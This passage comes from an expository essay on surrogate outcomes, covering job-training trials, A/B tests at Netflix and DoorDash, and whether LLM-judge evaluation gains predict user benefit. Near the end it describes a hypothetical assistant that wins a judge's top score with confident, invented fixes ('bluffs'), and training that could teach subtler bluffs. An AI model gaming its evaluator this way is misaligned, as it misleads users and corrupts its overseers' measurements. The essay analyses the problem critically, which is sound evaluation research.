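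The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The table compares this with predictions from different amounts of early data. The last two columns give the coefficients that test sufficiency and comparability. All figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Programme's remaining effect, given the proxies | Riverside's difference from other counties, given the proxies |
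|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 (1.0) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) | 2.4 (0.9) | −0.6 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 (0.6) | −1.5 (0.3) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.1) |

The index came close to the nine-year effect using only six quarters of data. Carrying the early effect forward would have given nearly twice the true value, because the programme's advantage faded. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 per quarter from six quarters of data, compared with an actual gain of $249.

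Matching the final effect is a fairly weak test of sufficiency. The three-quarter index of 4.2 points is also within two standard errors of the final effect of 6.4, but the direct test rejects sufficiency because the programme has a remaining effect of 2.4 points. By six quarters this remaining effect has fallen to 0.4 points, and Freedman's proportion explained has risen from 19% with one quarter of data to 94%, though the 95% interval for that estimate is still roughly 69% to 118%. Athey and colleagues already knew the final effect when they identified six quarters as enough, whereas someone running the programme in 1990 would have had to guess how many quarters were needed.

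The comparability test fails clearly at six quarters and beyond, yet the predictions remain good. The bias formula suggests why. If μ_E(S) and μ_O(S) are the average outcomes at proxy value S in the experiment and in the labelled data, the bias from a failure of comparability is, without background facts,

$$E\left[\{\mu_E(S)-\mu_O(S)\}\;\frac{\rho(S)-\rho}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right].$$

The fraction averages zero, so a gap that is the same at every proxy value causes no bias. The coefficient in the last column of the table measures this constant gap. It shows that Riverside's employment was lower than predicted, but the shortfall is the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the effect. A more useful test would check whether the gap changes with the proxies.

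### How large the bias could be

Athey and colleagues also derive limits on the bias for when an evaluator cannot test the assumptions. If outcomes at the same proxy value differ between arms by at most c, the estimated effect can be wrong by at most

$$c\;E\left[\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right].$$

If sufficiency holds but the labelled data and the experiment differ by at most c at each proxy value, the limit is

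$$c\;E\left[\frac{|\rho(S)-\rho|}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right].$$

For the assistant, the first limit is 0.99c and the second is 0.20c. A ten-point difference in success rates between the versions at the same verdict could bias the estimated effect by almost ten points, while labelled data that are wrong by up to ten points could bias it by only two. With labels from an even mix of both versions, the predicted gain was 4.2 points, so to be sure of a gain, the company would need to know that the two versions' success rates were within about four points of each other among passed answers and among failed answers. The actual gap for passed answers was 15 points.

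Without a value for c, the limits are usually too wide to help. Using only the fact that employment is a yes-or-no outcome, Athey and colleagues found that the Riverside effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points if sufficiency might fail, or from −7.6 to 19.4 points if comparability might fail instead. The second range is much wider than it would be for a treatment that barely changed its proxies, because the programme greatly changed early employment.

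Because sufficiency is hard to justify in isolation, "The Surrogate Index" recommends building a public library of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long-term results. An index that worked for several job-training programmes would be more credible for the next one. The Riverside result is only a first entry, and its labelled data came from trials of the same programme in the same state. An index built from unrelated employment records might predict less well.

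### Matching people across periods

Companies that test software changes can also get evidence about comparability by observing the same kind of user in several periods. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose choosing two periods and a time lag, then matching users across the periods who had the same proxy values at the start, the same background facts and the same treatment during the lag. If comparability holds, the matched users should have the same distribution of outcomes in both periods.

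A holiday or a change in season could make this test fail without biasing the estimated effect, so Huang and colleagues add a second test that allows outcomes to shift between periods as long as they shift equally in both arms. They match users across periods within each arm and fit a regression with terms for the arm, the period and their interaction. A nonzero interaction means that the shift depended on the arm, which is the type of change that matters for a comparison. However, exact matching leaves out users who have no counterpart in the other period.

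Huang and colleagues applied their forecasting method to two experiments on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. In both experiments, users kept receiving the new feature throughout. The surrogate index was designed for treatments that end early, such as a training course, so it leaves out any effects the treatment has after the proxies are measured. Huang and colleagues instead predict the next week's proxies from the current week's, separately for each arm, and repeat this until they reach the week of interest.

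The first experiment had about 1.3 million users and lasted seven weeks. The first two weeks of data gave a forecast of 1.35 for the final week's effect on search activity, and the actual effect was 1.28. Over all the remaining weeks, the average bias was 0.09, compared with 0.48 from assuming that the early effect would stay constant. But with three or four weeks of data, forecasts that assumed a constant effect had a smaller mean squared error despite their bias, because they varied less.

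### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked whether a surrogate index would have led Netflix to the same decisions as longer experiments. They used 1,098 arms from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms. The outcome was a measure of user behaviour averaged over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the same measure on each of the first 14 days.

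The index and the 63-day results agreed on statistical significance in about 95% of cases. This is weaker evidence for the index than it appears, because 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a method that never found an effect would have agreed 79% of the time. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because if 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the index results were not significant, the two can agree in at most 92.5% of cases.

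The index detected 65% of the changes that had a significant gain over 63 days. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had such a gain and none had a significant loss. Some of the remaining 21% may have had real gains that did not reach significance in the longer test.

Some of this agreement comes from the design of the comparison, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both estimates come from the same users. A chance difference between the groups therefore affects both estimates. A stricter test would compare the index with outcomes from days 15 to 63 in a separate group of users.

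Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are still worthwhile. Because these tests find 65% of the gains, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many, but two-week tests could increase its testing capacity by up to 300%. The argument assumes that an extra test costs little and that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to test.

The result may not carry over to other products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), written by industry practitioners, lists cases in which an early version of the outcome tends to be a poor proxy. Monthly active users, for example, has no obvious early version in a two-week test. Travel bookings are too infrequent to observe reliably in a short period, and a change that raises revenue now may reduce it later by driving people away. The practitioners also warn about new products and radical changes to existing ones.

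### Methods that relax the assumptions

Three methods from 2026 each address a different weakness of the surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden causes that affect both the proxy and the outcome, such as free time in the streaming example. The index overstated the gain because it attributed the high renewal rate of users with free time to watching. If the service could compare busy users who watch with busy users who don't, it would find that their renewal rates differ by ten percentage points. Multiplying this difference by the 250 new watchers gives the correct gain of 25 renewals.

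Hung and Chen's method is designed to estimate such an effect without observing the hidden cause, using two kinds of indirect measurement. The first must reflect the hidden cause, but must not affect the treatment or the proxy, or be affected by them. For example, a test score from before a training course might reflect ability. The second must be unrelated to the outcome once the hidden cause, the proxy and the background facts are known, as a survey of motivation after the course might be. The method adds the test score to the calibration function and chooses the function so that its errors are unrelated to the survey answers.

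In data from Job Corps, a US training programme for young people, the method came close to the experimental results where the ordinary index was biased. But nobody can fully check whether the indirect measurements meet their requirements, because the hidden cause is unobserved. The method also assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies, so it would not correct an evaluation in which longer answers harm users in ways the judge's score doesn't measure.

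*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sufficiency assumption by predicting later treatment effects from early ones, much as medical researchers predict effects from effects across trials. It uses 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, many with several outcome measures. For a new experiment, the method finds past experiments with a similar pattern of early effects and uses them to predict the effect on day 55 from the daily effects on days 6 to 19.

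A standard surrogate index can mispredict effects here because effects and outcome levels may change differently over time. Suppose orders usually fall by half between the third and eighth weeks, while a new feature's effect stays the same. A calibration function that halves early orders to predict later ones will also halve the predicted effect. Hartog and colleagues tested whether effects and control-group averages at DoorDash followed the same linear relationship over time, and rejected this (p = 0.000023). Assuming the relationships are linear, the test rejects the joint hypothesis that sufficiency and comparability both hold.

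They then predicted 50 later experiments at a time, using only earlier ones. Their method had smaller errors than methods that predicted each arm's average outcome. They had no data on individual users, so they could not compare it with the original surrogate index. The method also requires a large archive of long experiments and assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the archived ones.

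The third method produces a proxy that a clinical trial could use directly as its endpoint. Regulators generally do not accept an endpoint that includes facts from before treatment, such as age, because a company could manipulate it through its choice of patients (Margueritte, Balcıoğlu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*). The surrogate index normally includes these facts, and leaving them out can introduce bias if, for example, age affects both the proxy and the outcome.

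Margueritte and colleagues therefore look for a function h of the post-treatment measurements alone whose treatment effects match those on the outcome. They minimise

$$E_X\big[\{\tau_Y(X)-\tau_{h(S)}(X)\}^2\big],$$

where the two terms are the treatment's effects on the outcome and on h(S) among people with background facts X. Matching the effect in each group is important because almost any measurement that responds to treatment can match a single overall effect after rescaling. If a drug lowers blood pressure by ten units and the death rate by two points, for example, dividing the change in blood pressure by five matches the overall effect even if the drug saves lives in some other way.

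In simulations and in data from one real experiment, the learned endpoints predicted treatment effects better than established methods did. The training still relies on sufficiency, because τ_Y(X) comes from a surrogate index rather than from observed long-term outcomes under the treatment. If the available measurements had not captured whatever made encainide and flecainide deadly, an endpoint learned this way would not have captured it either.

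## Whether gains on an AI evaluation predict gains for users

DoorDash and Netflix could check their forecasts because each had a long record of finished experiments. A company that builds an AI product often has a similar record. For each past change, such as a new prompt or a different model, it knows the gain on its offline evaluation, in which a judge scores answers to a fixed set of test questions. It also knows the effect on users from a live experiment. The company wants to know whether it can decide whether to release the next change using the evaluation alone.

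Whether gains on an AI evaluation predict gains for users is a question of trial-level surrogacy. Each change i has a true effect on the evaluation, τ_S,i, and a true effect on users, τ_Y,i.

### Sufficiency within experiments and prediction across them

It may seem that a proxy that is sufficient in every past experiment must also predict which changes help users. Schultzberg disproves this with a constructed case. In experiment i, let the proxy and the outcome be

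$$S = \delta_i T + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = b_i S + \text{noise},$$

where T is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, and the noise in Y is independent of both S and T. The version affects the outcome only through the proxy, so the proxy is sufficient in every experiment. The change raises the proxy by δ_i and the outcome by b_i δ_i. Now suppose the company's experiments are an even mix of four types.

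| Effect on proxy (δ) | Slope (b) | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +½ | +1 |
| 2 | −½ | −1 |

Whether the proxy rises by one or by two, the change is as likely to harm users as to help them.

This can happen because sufficiency requires the relation between proxy and outcome to be the same in both arms of an experiment, but not in different experiments. The constructed case lacks comparability between experiments, because b varies from one to another. If b were the same in every experiment, the effect on users would always be b times the effect on the proxy, and the company could predict it exactly.

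For the opposite case, let

$$S = \delta_i T + \text{noise}_1, \qquad Y = \delta_i T + \text{noise}_2,$$

with two independent sources of noise. Every change now has exactly the same effect on the proxy and on the outcome, so prediction across experiments is perfect. But the proxy is not sufficient. Among cases with the same proxy value, the average outcome is 0 for the old version and δ_i for the new one. Offline evaluation can work like this. The score on one test question reveals little about any particular user, but the average scores of two versions may still show which one serves users better.

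### Removing noise from past results

Schultzberg gives the example of a company with a customer-support agent. The evaluation measures how often a judge considers the agent's replies correct, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent resolves without a human agent or a second contact within seven days. The company has made 200 past changes, and it can only estimate their true effects. Those effects average 0.5 percentage points on the evaluation, with a standard deviation of 2, and 0.05 points on the resolution rate, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The R-squared between the two sets of true effects is 0.6.

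Each estimated evaluation gain has a standard error of 1 point, and each estimated effect on users has a standard error of 0.3 points. This noise adds to the variance of the estimates.

| | Variance of true effects | Variance from noise | Variance of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Resolution rate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The covariance between the two effects is about 0.465. Noise does not change it on average, because the two estimates come from separate data and their errors are independent. The true R-squared is 0.465² / (4 × 0.09), or 0.6, but the estimates give 0.465² / (5 × 0.18), or 0.24. In general,

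$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = R^2 \times \frac{\text{Var}(\tau_S)}{\text{Var}(\tau_S)+\sigma_S^2} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\tau_Y)}{\text{Var}(\tau_Y)+\sigma_Y^2},$$

where σ_S and σ_Y are the standard errors. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5. A company that saw an R-squared of 0.24 might abandon a useful evaluation when the real problem was that its experiments were small.

The correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from each observed variance before calculating R-squared. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5, and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53. The corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17 in either direction, so even 200 experiments give only a rough estimate of the relation's strength.

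Noise can also exaggerate the relation between the proxy and the outcome if the company measures both on the same users, because the errors in the two estimates are then correlated. The covariance of the estimates is the covariance of the true effects plus the average covariance of the errors (*The Noise Is the Signal*, 2026). Netflix had this problem with its short-term and long-term metrics. Using 96 comparisons, *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that correlated errors inflated the apparent relation, especially in small samples, and corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the error covariance. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a company that makes no such correction may choose a proxy whose link to the outcome is mostly noise.

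In the support example, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors would raise the estimated R-squared from 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 0.98. Having a judge score the same conversations that the live experiment measures can inflate the estimate in this way, which scoring a separate set of test questions largely avoids.

The company's record may also be incomplete, because many teams run a live experiment only if a change has already done well offline. Schultzberg shows that this selection can raise the corrected estimate of R-squared, even though it would be expected to weaken the observed relation by leaving only changes with similar scores. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.5, the true R-squared is 0.6, and the team tested only changes with above-average evaluation gains. The variance of the recorded gains is then only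 0.545. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves 0.045, and dividing by this small number gives an R-squared of about 2.4. Since R-squared cannot exceed 1, the standard repair reduces the estimate to 1, which is still well above the true 0.6. The company can make a better correction if it knows which rule the team used to choose changes for testing.

### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing

To turn the relation into a decision, Schultzberg assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones and that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution. Given a measured gain d, the effect on users then has a normal distribution with mean m(d) and variance v:

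$$m(d) = \mu_Y + \frac{\text{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y)}{\text{Var}(\tau_S)+\sigma_S^2}\,(d-\mu_S), \qquad v = \text{Var}(\tau_Y) - \frac{\text{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y)^2}{\text{Var}(\tau_S)+\sigma_S^2}$$

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes. For the support agent, m(d) is 0.05 + 0.093 × (d − 0.5) and the standard deviation, √v, is 0.216. Each extra point gained on the evaluation therefore adds less than a tenth of a point to the predicted gain in the resolution rate.

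Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that does not help users. A normal variable has a 10% chance of falling at least 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so m(d) must be at least 1.28 × 0.216, or 0.277 points. Solving for d gives a release threshold of 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the company can reject a change without a live test if m(d) is at most −0.277, which means an evaluation gain of −3.02 points or lower. Changes with gains between these two thresholds need a live test.

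A gain of two points is not enough, even though it is two standard errors from zero, because such a change still has a 19% chance of harming users. That is much lower than the 43% for a change picked at random, but almost twice the accepted risk.

With these thresholds, the company releases 14% of changes and rejects 6% without a live experiment. The other 80% still need one. About 5% of the released changes harm users, because the risk is 10% only at the threshold and most released changes score higher. The next table shows how these percentages depend on the strength of the relation, with the same 10% limit and evaluation noise.

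| True R-squared | Release threshold (points) | Released | Rejected | Tested live | Released changes that harm users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

Even with an R-squared of 0.9, the company has to test more than half its changes, because many have effects too close to zero for an evaluation with a one-point standard error to show whether they are positive or negative. At an R-squared of 0.6, halving the standard error lowers the release threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

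These figures are for a company that knows the true averages, variances and covariance. In practice, a company has to estimate them from past changes. Schultzberg simulated this estimation with a stricter 5% limit and an R-squared of 0.6.

| Past changes | Average share of released changes that harm users | Histories that lead to a share above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
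| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The average is well below the limit, but a company has only one history. With 100 past changes, it has a one-in-five chance of getting a rule that breaks the limit, and in the worst simulated history the share was 16.8%. A company can reduce this chance by aiming for a lower risk than it would accept. The average also depends on released changes scoring well above the threshold. If developers adjust changes only until they just clear the threshold, more releases will carry close to the maximum risk.

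### The headline experiments

Schultzberg applied the method to the Upworthy archive, using one pair of headlines from each of 183 experiments. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. The outcome was the click rate.

Real differences accounted for 93% of the variance in the estimated effects on clarity and 74% in the estimated effects on clicks, so noise would have reduced the R-squared by only about a third. After correction for noise, the R-squared was still only 0.023. By the usual approximation for 183 pairs, the true value is unlikely to be above about 0.10. The release threshold was 134 points, but a headline can gain at most 100, so the company would have had to test every change live.

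A headline can attract clicks because it is unclear about what the article contains, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. The study does show that a precisely measured score can be almost useless for predicting a particular outcome, and that in that case the rule leads to live tests instead of bad releases. It does not show that language models cannot predict clicks. The same model did better when Persson and colleagues asked it to predict clicks directly, but they tested only an average effect, not whether it could pick the better headline in each experiment.

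The weak overall relation also doesn't rule out a stronger one for some kinds of headline, since clarity might help one kind and hurt another. Schultzberg divided the experiments into ten classes by the first text feature that the new headline added or removed, but each class had only 9 to 27 experiments. The estimated R-squared reached 0.15 in one class, but none of the relations was distinguishable from zero. Schultzberg also set aside half the click data to check whether released headlines did better. The rule released none, so the study provides no evidence about how well the headlines it releases would perform.

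### Mixing different kinds of change

A company with few past experiments on each kind of change may pool them, which can create a correlation between the effects on the evaluation and on users that does not exist within any kind. Suppose prompt edits lower both the evaluation score and the users' outcome by three points on average, and model replacements raise both by three points on average. Within each kind, the two effects vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so the R-squared is zero. If half the changes are of each kind, the pooled covariance is 9 and each pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the pooled R-squared is 81/100, or 0.81.

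The evaluation gain in this example shows only whether the change was a prompt edit or a model replacement, which the company already knew, so it doesn't help the company choose between two prompt edits. Comparisons of whole AI systems have the same weakness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding systems of widely differing quality can inflate the correlation between a judge's ranking and a human one, even if the judge cannot tell the best systems apart.

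Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case, with an R-squared of 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for a second kind. Pooling the two gave an R-squared of 0.27. The company applied the pooled rule, with a 5% limit, to the second kind. It released 9.8% of those changes, and 10.6% of the released ones harmed users. A separate rule for the second kind would have set the threshold at 13.5 points and sent all of those changes to a live test.

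The company can test whether the slope is the same for each kind of change and whether a rule fitted to some experiments predicts the results of others. But these checks can miss kinds of change that nobody has thought to separate. In another simulation, one change in five belonged to an unrecognised group in which the evaluation predicted gains for users poorly. The estimated R-squared was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, yet 26% of the released changes harmed users when the limit was 10%. The R-squared averages over both groups, so it can be accurate while the risk among the highest-scoring changes is far too high.

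### What the company stops seeing after release

Once the company starts using the rule, it measures the effect on users only for changes with evaluation gains between −3.02 and 2.94 points. Schultzberg proves that any share of the changes the company releases without a live test, from none to all, could be harming users without altering the data from the live tests it still runs.

In a simulation of this problem, a company considered 150 changes in each period. High scores meant better outcomes until the seventh period. From then on, each point of true evaluation gain beyond two lowered the outcome by 0.08 points. The company went on releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them harmed users, three times the promised maximum. Monitoring the changes that still went to live tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

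The remedy is to randomly choose some of the changes that qualify for direct release and run a live experiment on them anyway. The company can release such a change to most users immediately while a small group keeps the old version. When the company audited 40% of qualifying changes this way, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods, and then went back to testing everything. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run.

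Audits also give the company a specific prediction to check. In the support example, released changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. If they had stopped helping, the company would have an 80% chance of noticing after about eight audits with the usual standard error of 0.3 points. If it audits 40% of qualifying changes, it would need about 20 of them to get eight audits. Only 14% of its changes qualify, so it would have to develop nearly 150 changes first, which would take almost three years at 50 changes a year.

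### Company comparisons of offline and live results

Several companies published comparisons of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Most of these companies built both the product and the evaluation, and they benefit if the evaluation appears to predict success. Spotify, Schultzberg's employer, has the opposite interest because it sells a platform for running live experiments.

The choice of experiments can make an evaluation look better than it is. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines language models that predict which of two web-page designs will win an A/B test. In published collections of such tests, the new design usually wins, so a model that always picks it is right 75–85% of the time without helping anyone choose between designs. The same strategy would do badly in ordinary product development. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of the company's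 A/B tests lead it to release an improvement.

Some reports contain too few changes to support a conclusion. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) finds that offline and live gains agreed in direction for two successive versions of each of two advertising systems. Four matches out of four would happen 6% of the time by chance if gains and losses were equally likely, and more often if the team tested only changes it expected to succeed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a large five-week experiment at a video service. Showing explanations that had passed the service's judge increased the number of sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%. But the control group saw no explanations, so the experiment shows that explanations help but doesn't test whether better-scoring ones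 help more.

Other companies report strong correlations. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a judge's overall scores for proposed product strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with live results, or an R-squared of 0.45. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, then averaged its scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of heart emojis. The 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end.

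Unlike the clarity score, this score was designed to predict the exact outcome that Meta measured. That outcome is only a proxy for satisfaction, since users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues warn that slower outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, are much harder to predict. They had not trained any of the ten versions to raise the score, so the correlation is weak evidence about versions trained to do so.

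*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the digital bank Nubank that answers questions about card deliveries. The paper compares ten versions with an original that could only look up help articles and transfer customers to a person. Versions with lower failure rates on the offline evaluation generally had more satisfied customers. The two that improved most offline, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, raised the bank's satisfaction score by up to 37 points, while one that barely improved offline had almost no effect on satisfaction.

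Gupta and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that offline improvements reliably predict live ones. The developers added abilities over successive versions, such as tracking a delivery and ordering a replacement card, so later versions keep much of the improvement made in earlier ones. Two measures that both rise over a series of versions will be correlated even if the size of each step in one doesn't predict the size of the step in the other. Comparing each version with the one before it would be a better test. The team also used the evaluation to drop unpromising versions before launch, so nobody knows how much customers would have liked them.

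The relation between offline gains and user satisfaction varied widely among Nubank's other agents. An agent for overdue loans raised satisfaction by 40 points, although its offline failure rate fell by only 3.5 points. An agent for credit limits raised satisfaction by only 4.5 points, although failures fell by 15 points on one offline measure and 11 on another. Each agent had its own evaluation, so the failure rates aren't directly comparable. But a company that applied the loan agent's ratio to the credit-limit agent would have overestimated the gain in satisfaction by a factor of about 28 or 38, depending on the offline measure.

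The largest of these comparisons also comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours, and used it to score each version of the assistant on the same 4,832 cases. They combined this score with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new model was in a higher capability tier than the old one. They fixed the formula in advance and compared its predictions with effects on user engagement in later experiments. The table covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments. A wrong call is a prediction for which the live effect was significant in the opposite direction.

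| Models compared | Comparisons | Significant live effects | Score alone: correct / wrong calls | Combined formula: correct / wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 33 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 |

The score alone almost always predicted the wrong direction when the models came from different tiers, but never when they came from the same tier. This is a real case where an evaluation's meaning depends on the kind of change. The formula corrects the error mainly because it includes the tiers. In an earlier set of five experiments, knowing the tiers was enough to get the direction right in nearly every comparison between tiers.

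Meta's teams mostly want to compare prompts or training stages of one model, usually within a tier. Within a tier, the formula made only two more correct calls than the score alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The live effect was too uncertain to confirm or refute 17 of the formula's calls. Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to decide which changes to test first, but advise against using it to launch changes automatically. They add that engagement is not the same as benefit to users, since people may return because the first answer failed.

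Microsoft found no dependable relation between five offline benchmarks and live results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code as programmers type (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). It analysed two phases of development separately, with up to ten versions in each. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number tested, and some changed sign between phases. For example, versions that more often made no suggestion tended to have more of their code accepted and kept in the first phase, but less in the second.

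One benchmark gave higher scores to versions that made good suggestions in common editing situations. Versions that scored higher on it had slightly more suggestions accepted, but the score had a much stronger correlation with the number of suggestions programmers dismissed (0.84 in the first phase and 0.60 in the second). The score may partly measure how often a version makes suggestions. Higher scores on the most promising benchmark went with fewer dismissals in both phases (correlations of −0.71 and −0.45), though the 95% interval for the second phase ran from −0.92 to +0.34.

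Ten experiments are too few to detect most useful relations, so these results don't prove that the benchmarks are useless. If the true R-squared were 0.6 and noise reduced the observed value to 0.24, as in the support example, ten experiments would produce a significant correlation only about 30% of the time.

More experiments would not help a benchmark that scores only the model's output predict the effects of changes outside the model. When Gong and colleagues kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals fell by 22%. Both versions would have scored the same on such a benchmark.

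## Proxies under optimisation and in real use

A company that trusts its judge will soon use it to optimise the assistant's answers as well as to evaluate them. It can have the assistant write several answers to each question and send the one with the highest score, or it can train the assistant to score well. Either use changes which answers users see, so a calibration function learned from ordinary answers may not apply to the new ones.

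### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Suppose the judge gives each answer a low, high or top score. Of every 100 answers, 68 score low, and 40% of these solve the problem. Another 30 score high, and 80% of these solve it. The other two are bluffs, which describe an invented fix in confident detail. Bluffs get the top score, but only 10% of them solve the problem.

The company has the assistant write n answers to each question and sends the one with the best score. It sends a bluff whenever at least one of the n answers is a bluff, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. To predict the results, the company uses 200 labelled ordinary answers. Only about four of these have the top score, so the company groups them with other high-scoring answers and calculates a 76% success rate for the group.

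| Answers per question | Sent answers that are bluffs | Problems solved, predicted | Problems solved, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 8% | 68% | 66% |
| 16 | 28% | 76% | 61% |
| 64 | 73% | 76% | 29% |

Choosing among four answers helps users, but choosing among 64 leaves them much worse off than sending them the first answer. The prediction fails because selection moves most of the sent answers into a range where the company had almost no labels.

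More labels would solve this particular problem. Selection by score depends only on the score, so it can't change the success rate among answers to the same question with the same score. The company could discover the bluffs by labelling 100 top-scoring answers directly, whereas a random sample would need about 5,000 answers to include that many.

Training can make the score insufficient in ways that old labels can't reveal, however many there are, because it changes how the assistant writes. If bluffing earns a reward, the assistant may learn subtler bluffs that get a high score instead of the top one. The success rate of high-scoring answers then falls below 80%, so the score is no longer sufficient for comparing the assistant before and after training.

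### Agreement among answers to the same question

An evaluator usually checks a judge on answers to many different questions, but selection depends on how well it ranks answers to the same one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from similar systems. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data. The main measure was the share of the possible gain that the judge recovered:

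$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{average quality of judge's choice} - \text{average quality of a random choice}}{\text{average quality of best answer} - \text{average quality of a random choice}}$$

The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

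Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These shares imply that about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts, and only 0.06 from differences between answers to the same prompt. The judge's scores mostly reflected which prompts got good answers from every system, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

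By the same figures, a straight-line calibration fitted to all the answers would predict about twice the actual gain from selection. The score is therefore not sufficient for comparing selected answers with unselected ones unless the calibration also accounts for the prompt.

Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Gain recovered |
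|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt, the share of the gain recovered equals the within-prompt correlation, however many answers there are to choose from. The two are close for all five judges. Calibrating the scores with a non-decreasing function improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it didn't change the order of the answers.

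GPT-5 supplied the outcome scores in Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study of these systems. If the reference scores here are the same ones, GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it resembles GPT-5. But it would then be puzzling that GPT-5 itself agreed so weakly with those scores.

When Landesberg added answers from the deliberately unhelpful system, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among plausible answers.

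About two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt had tied scores. Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, some of which included an unhelpful answer. This is better evidence for comparing answers than Sood's, because the judge actually compared them. But in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, scoring each answer did better than comparing every pair.

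Most companies would choose among several answers from one model. When Landesberg tested this, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge recovered just 2% of the possible gain. The true share could be considerably higher, because the test used only 24 prompts.

### Training against a reward model

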